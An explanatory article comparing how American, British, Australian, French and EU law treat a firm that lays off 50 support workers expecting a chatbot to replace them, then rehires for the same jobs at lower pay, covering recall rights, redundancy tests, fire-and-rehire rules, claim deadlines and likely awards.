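Union contracts can protect workers much better. Many give laid-off members a right of recall, usually by seniority and for a fixed period such as one or two years. With such a clause, the firm would have to call back its former support staff before hiring anyone else. It would also have to pay them the contract's wage for the job, so it could not cut pay by 15% unless the union agreed. But only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

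For everyone else, a low offer is a legal problem mainly when the employer makes it for a forbidden reason. Federal law bans discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and some other characteristics, and by age for people 40 or over. If the firm offered $34,000 to all 50 former workers, discrimination would be hard to show. If it offered $40,000 to the younger ones and $34,000 to the older ones, it would need a very good explanation. An employer also can't make someone a worse offer to punish them for an earlier discrimination complaint.

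Many of the 50 will have signed away legal claims in return for severance pay. But a release of federal age discrimination claims can't cover events after the worker signs it, so a worker could still sue over an offer made in June.

Michael Weiss, a Los Angeles lawyer whose client faced a retaliation claim after offering a former manager 15% less, told Quartz that the risk comes from what employers say during these conversations. He has seen companies admit to "testing the waters" or assume that someone will accept less out of desperation. Taking advantage of desperation is not in itself discrimination, but if a manager writes that a 58-year-old will take anything, the worker's lawyer can use it as evidence of age discrimination.

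Quartz says employers in "right-to-work" states, unlike those in California, can often make such offers with little consequence. But right-to-work laws bar unions and employers from making union fees a condition of employment. Employers' freedom to dismiss workers comes from at-will employment, which is also the rule in California, though California has stronger laws on wages and retaliation than most states.

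### Britain

British employers need a fair reason, such as redundancy, to dismiss an employee who has worked for them long enough. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a dismissal is a redundancy if the main cause is that the business's needs for employees to do a particular kind of work "have ceased or diminished or are expected to cease or diminish". This change can be temporary and can happen for any reason.

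The word "expected" helps a firm that was wrong about its software. If its managers genuinely expected in January that the chatbot would reduce the need for support staff, the dismissals were redundancies, even though the firm needed people again by June. The June advertisement doesn't change the reason for the dismissals, but it can be evidence that the managers never believed the reason they gave, especially if the firm's January budget included 50 salaries of £34,000.

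Even a real redundancy can be unfair if the employer handles it badly, for example by choosing people arbitrarily or ignoring other vacancies. Employers planning at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must also consult employee representatives. For 50 people, the consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal. If the firm skipped this, a tribunal could award each worker up to 90 days' pay.

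The UK government doubled that maximum on 6 April 2026, according to its *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). For these 50 workers, the maximum rises from about £490,000 to about £990,000. Failing to consult could therefore cost far more than a year of lower wages would save.

Unfair dismissal claims are a smaller threat to the firm. Until the end of 2026, employees generally need two years' service to bring one. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal, about 6.3 million employees have between six months' and two years' service with their employer and so have very limited protection. The main award to a support worker on £40,000 can't exceed a year's pay. Few awards come close to the limit, and the median in 2023/24 was £6,746. If all 50 workers won that amount, the firm would pay about £337,000, a little more than it saves in the first year.

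Most of these workers would probably miss the deadline. The time limit for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six for events on or after 1 October 2026, according to *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a notice from the Communication Workers Union's Eastern No5 Branch. Someone dismissed in mid-January 2026 fell under the old limit and had only until mid-April, two months before the advertisement appeared. A tribunal can accept a late claim if the worker could not reasonably have brought it in time. The worker could argue that the advertisement was the first sign that something was wrong, but would have to win that argument before the tribunal considered the dismissal.

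### Britain's new rules on fire and rehire

"Fire and rehire" means dismissing employees to rehire them, or hire others, on new, usually worse contracts. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* (2026), the practice is currently legal if the employer has a sound business reason and acts reasonably.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will make it automatically unfair to dismiss someone in order to fill substantially the same job at lower pay. The rule will apply whether the employer rehires the same person or hires someone else, and however long the worker has been employed. It will also cover cuts to pensions or leave and changes to total hours.

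A private employer can escape the automatic finding only if it was in financial trouble that threatened its survival and it could not reasonably have avoided the change. A profitable firm that wanted to save £300,000 would not qualify. The law firm Crossland Solicitors, in *Employment Rights Act 2025*, puts "or" between the two conditions, but the Act requires both.

These rules are not in force yet. The factsheet gave 1 January 2027 as the start date, but in October the government moved it to March, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026). The current code of practice on dismissal and re-engagement will also lapse in March. Crossland Solicitors expect its replacement only in the summer, which would leave employers without a code for the first few months of the stricter rules.

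The timing makes a big difference to support staff who lose their jobs in January.

| Month of dismissal | Service needed for an ordinary claim | Time to claim | Limit on the main award | Ban on firing to refill for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Two years | Three months | A year's pay at most | No |
| January 2027 | Six months | Six months | None | No |
| January 2028 | Six months | Six months | None | Yes, if it starts in March 2027 as planned |

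A worker dismissed in mid-January 2027 would have until mid-July to claim, so an advertisement in June would appear shortly before that deadline. But the firm could have dismissed people to refill their jobs at lower pay without the dismissals being automatically unfair, because the new rules concern the reason for a dismissal and start two months too late.

Even in 2028, the workers' case would depend on why the firm dismissed them. If its managers honestly expected the chatbot to do the work, they did not dismiss anyone in order to hire cheaper staff, so the ban would not apply and they could refill all 50 jobs at £34,000. The new rule is therefore strongest against AI washing and of little use when managers sincerely overestimated AI.

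Another new rule, also due in March, covers firms that replace employees with people they don't employ, such as agency workers or freelancers. It closes a gap in the 1996 definition of redundancy, which depends on the need for *employees* to do the work. If a firm passes its customer chats to an agency, it needs fewer employees even though customers ask as many questions as before. Under the 2025 Act, a tribunal will instead consider whether the firm's need for the *activities* has fallen. If it hasn't, and the firm dismissed its staff to bring in the agency, the dismissals will be automatically unfair unless the firm was in severe financial trouble.

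The rule also applies if the firm brings back the dismissed worker as a freelancer. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it doesn't cover transfers under TUPE, the regulations that move staff to a new employer along with their work. It also doesn't stop a firm from replacing staff with software, because it applies only when people take over the work.

The government estimates from 2022 survey data that fewer than 1% of employers use fire and rehire in a year, but it admits that the evidence is limited. The estimate may also miss employers that announce redundancies and recruit cheaper staff five months later, because they might not think of this as fire and rehire.

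### Australia

Australian employers have a complete defence to an unfair dismissal claim if the redundancy was genuine. Under the Fair Work Act 2009, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs *anyone* to do the person's job because of changes in how the business operates, and has followed any duty to consult in the worker's award or enterprise agreement. The defence fails if the employer could reasonably have moved the person to another job in the business or in a related company.

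The word "anyone" makes this test stricter than Britain's 1996 definition. A firm that gives the same job to a cheaper recruit or a contractor fails the test, because it still needs someone to do the job. Software is presumably not "anyone", so a firm can meet the test if software really takes over the job.

As in Britain, the reason at the time of dismissal is what counts, and the June advertisement would be evidence of that reason. The firm could still have a defence if it could show that it honestly had no need for the jobs in January. In the Commonwealth Bank dispute, the union avoided this difficulty by challenging the cuts while the workers were still employed and calls were visibly rising.

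In August 2025, the High Court made the redeployment part of the test harder for employers to meet, in a case about a coal mine that had dismissed employees while keeping contractors. It held that the Fair Work Commission may consider whether the employer could have given the contractors' work to its own staff. A firm that dismisses 50 support workers while paying an outside call centre might have to explain why none of them could take over the call centre's work. The Fair Work Act also forbids dismissing an employee in order to hire them back as an independent contractor for substantially the same work.

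The deadline is again the weak point, because workers have only 21 days to bring an unfair dismissal claim. That would expire in early February, and the Commission extends it only in exceptional circumstances. A worker who wins can get the job back or up to 26 weeks' pay, which would be A$20,000 in this case.

If the redundancy is genuine, staff with at least a year's service still receive four to 16 weeks' redundancy pay. An enterprise agreement might also prevent the pay cut in June, since the firm can't pay a new recruit less than the agreement's rate for the job.

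### France

France is the only one of these countries that gives dismissed workers a general right to hear about the June jobs. Employees dismissed for economic reasons have priority for rehiring for one year after their contract ends, under *Article L1233-45 of the French Labour Code*. Employers must tell them about any vacancy that suits their qualifications, including any they have gained since leaving. Employers must also inform the staff representatives, which makes it harder to fill the jobs quietly.

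The right to priority in rehiring covers individual as well as collective dismissals, according to the French government's official guidance, Service-Public's *Priority for rehiring a former employee dismissed for economic reasons*. But workers have to ask for it within the year. A worker who is angry about the layoff or throws away the paperwork could easily fail to ask, so the dismissal letter must mention the priority. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for employment cases, cited this requirement in a February ruling.

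The firm advertises in June, within the year, so it must contact every former support worker who has asked. If it doesn't, *Article L1235-13 of the French Labour Code* requires a court to award each worker at least one month's salary, about €3,300 here. Workers have two years to bring this claim, according to the legal publisher Éditions Lefebvre Dalloz in its report on the case of an engineer dismissed for economic reasons in 2014.

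The French article on rehiring priority does not mention pay. The firm could comply by offering its former staff their old work at €34,000, unless a collective agreement sets a higher minimum. Anyone who accepted would fit The Next Web's headline exactly. The right makes it more likely that the same people return, but it doesn't guarantee them the same pay.

The firm might still have broken the rules on dismissal. French law accepts technological change as an economic reason for dismissal, even at a profitable company, but the employer must remove or transform the job and, before dismissing anyone, must look for other work for them. If the same jobs reappear in June, a worker can argue that the firm never removed them. French workers have 12 months to challenge an economic dismissal, so they could still use the advertisement as evidence. A worker with ten years' service who won would normally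 receive three to ten months' pay.

A firm with 50 or more staff that plans at least ten economic dismissals within 30 days must also get the labour authorities to approve a job-protection plan. CCI Paris Île-de-France, a chamber of commerce, lists this plan, rehiring priority and redeployment leave among the measures that support dismissed workers. So the French firm would have had to defend its AI project to officials and staff representatives before anyone left.

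### European works councils

TNW suggested in the same article that a revised European directive would soon govern AI layoffs, writing that it "will require consultation before such decisions" and would be backed by financial penalties. This is true of some large cross-border layoffs, but the directive does not cover the firm with 400 employees at all.

The rules on European works councils apply to companies or groups with at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), including at least 150 in each of two EU countries, according to the legal news site Mondaq. These companies don't automatically have a council. Management, or at least 100 employees or their representatives from two countries, must first start negotiations.

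The council deals only with transnational matters. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), a decision is transnational if management can reasonably expect it to affect workers in more than one member state, or if it affects workers in one country and its consequences are likely to affect workers in another. Trivial effects, individual employment matters and ordinary operational decisions don't count.

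Suppose a group with 3,000 employees dismisses 50 support staff in Lyon and gives their work to a chatbot. The group has to consult only under French rules. If it plans to move the work to its office in Kraków, workers in two countries are affected and the European works council probably has a role. If the work goes to Manila, no second EU country is involved unless the change also affects workers elsewhere in Europe. The directive may therefore not cover some of the offshoring that Forrester predicted.

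Where it applies, management must give the council enough information to assess the likely effects in depth, and a chance to give an opinion, before making the decision. If the opinion comes within a reasonable time, management must reply in writing, with reasons, before it goes ahead. But the council can't block the decision. Consultation is "without prejudice to the responsibilities of management", so a company can listen, explain why it disagrees and go ahead with all the planned dismissals.

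A written reply could still matter in an AI layoff because management would have to explain why it thought the software was ready. Employee representatives who know the work could point out what the software would miss, which might prevent a mistake in some companies. But management can sometimes withhold information if sharing it would seriously harm the business.

The penalties will depend on the country. Each government must set fines that deter companies from skipping consultation, either by taking annual turnover into account or by making the fines a similar deterrent in another way, but the directive sets no minimum amount. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, notes that countries could also suspend a company's decision until it has consulted the council. That would deter companies much more than a fine, because they would have to keep paying the staff in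 the meantime.

Governments must write the directive into national law by 1 January 2028, the deadline TNW gave, but they don't have to apply most of the new rules until 2 January 2029. Companies planning to replace staff with AI in 2027 or 2028 will still be under the 2009 directive, which already requires consultation but has vaguer definitions and weaker enforcement.

National rules will matter more for most AI layoffs in Europe. Another directive, from 1998, requires employers throughout the EU to consult workers' representatives about collective redundancies, even if only one country is involved. TNW was therefore right that consultation is a legal duty in Europe, but it cited the wrong law for most employers. None of these directives regulates what an employer pays when it refills the jobs.

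### Correcting a mistake or returning to a job

Employers can reasonably argue that they should be free to change their minds. A firm that cuts 50 jobs and finds that the chatbot can't do the work should hire people again, for its customers' sake as much as its own. If advertising the jobs again exposes it to 50 lawsuits, it may prefer to leave customers waiting or buy better software. The job may also have changed. If the chatbot now answers half of the questions, the firm might need 30 people with more skill rather than the original 50.

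British employers raised a related objection to the first draft of the fire and rehire rules. Several commentators thought the draft would have given staff a veto over any change to their contracts, according to *ERA reforms in depth*, Bowery's article for the law firm Burges Salmon. In July 2025 the government narrowed the automatic protection to certain terms, including pay, so an employer that needs people to work in a different office can still argue that its dismissals were fair.

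Unions argue for recall rights on the grounds that managers misjudged the software and workers bore the loss. Each support worker lost five months' wages, almost 17,000. A right to return costs the employer little by comparison, since former staff already know the job and need less training than new hires. It also discourages firms from using AI as a pretext to get rid of older or better-paid workers, because the firm would have to offer those workers the jobs first if it refilled them.

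The unions make a convincing case that dismissed workers should get the first offer. An employer that really wants to correct a mistake loses very little by telling them about the job, and it can still choose a different mix of skills if the work has changed. Guaranteeing the old salary in every case is harder to justify. If AI has made the job easier, or market pay has fallen, the firm might hire fewer people at £40,000 than it would at £34,000.

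A right to the first offer does little on its own to protect pay, because it changes neither what the worker could earn elsewhere nor what a newcomer would accept. American recall clauses protect pay better because the union contract that contains them normally sets the wage too, so a unionised worker in Ohio could be better protected against a pay cut than a French worker with a statutory right to return.

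### What the 50 workers would get

The table's entries apply if the worker meets the service requirements and, where a claim is needed, a tribunal or court accepts it in time.

| Where they worked | If the firm honestly expected AI to do the work | If it planned all along to refill the jobs for less |
|---|---|---|
| United States, no union | Up to 60 days' pay, only if the firm owed notice and didn't give it | The same |
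| United States, with a recall clause | First call on the June jobs at the contract wage | The same, and possibly a claim that the firm broke the contract |
| Britain, dismissed January 2026 | Redundancy pay | Probably an award for unfair dismissal, limited to a year's pay plus a basic award |
| Britain, dismissed after the March 2027 rules start | Redundancy pay | An award for automatically unfair dismissal, with no limit on compensation for losses |
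| Australia | Redundancy pay | The job back, or up to 26 weeks' pay |
| France | Severance pay, and news of the June jobs for those who ask | The same, plus compensation for a dismissal without a valid reason |

Only a recall clause or a reinstatement order would return any of the 50 workers to 40,000 a year. British tribunals can also order reinstatement, but they rarely do. In the other cases, the workers would at best receive a payment for losing the old job, and any who wanted the new one would have to negotiate for more than 34,000 themselves.
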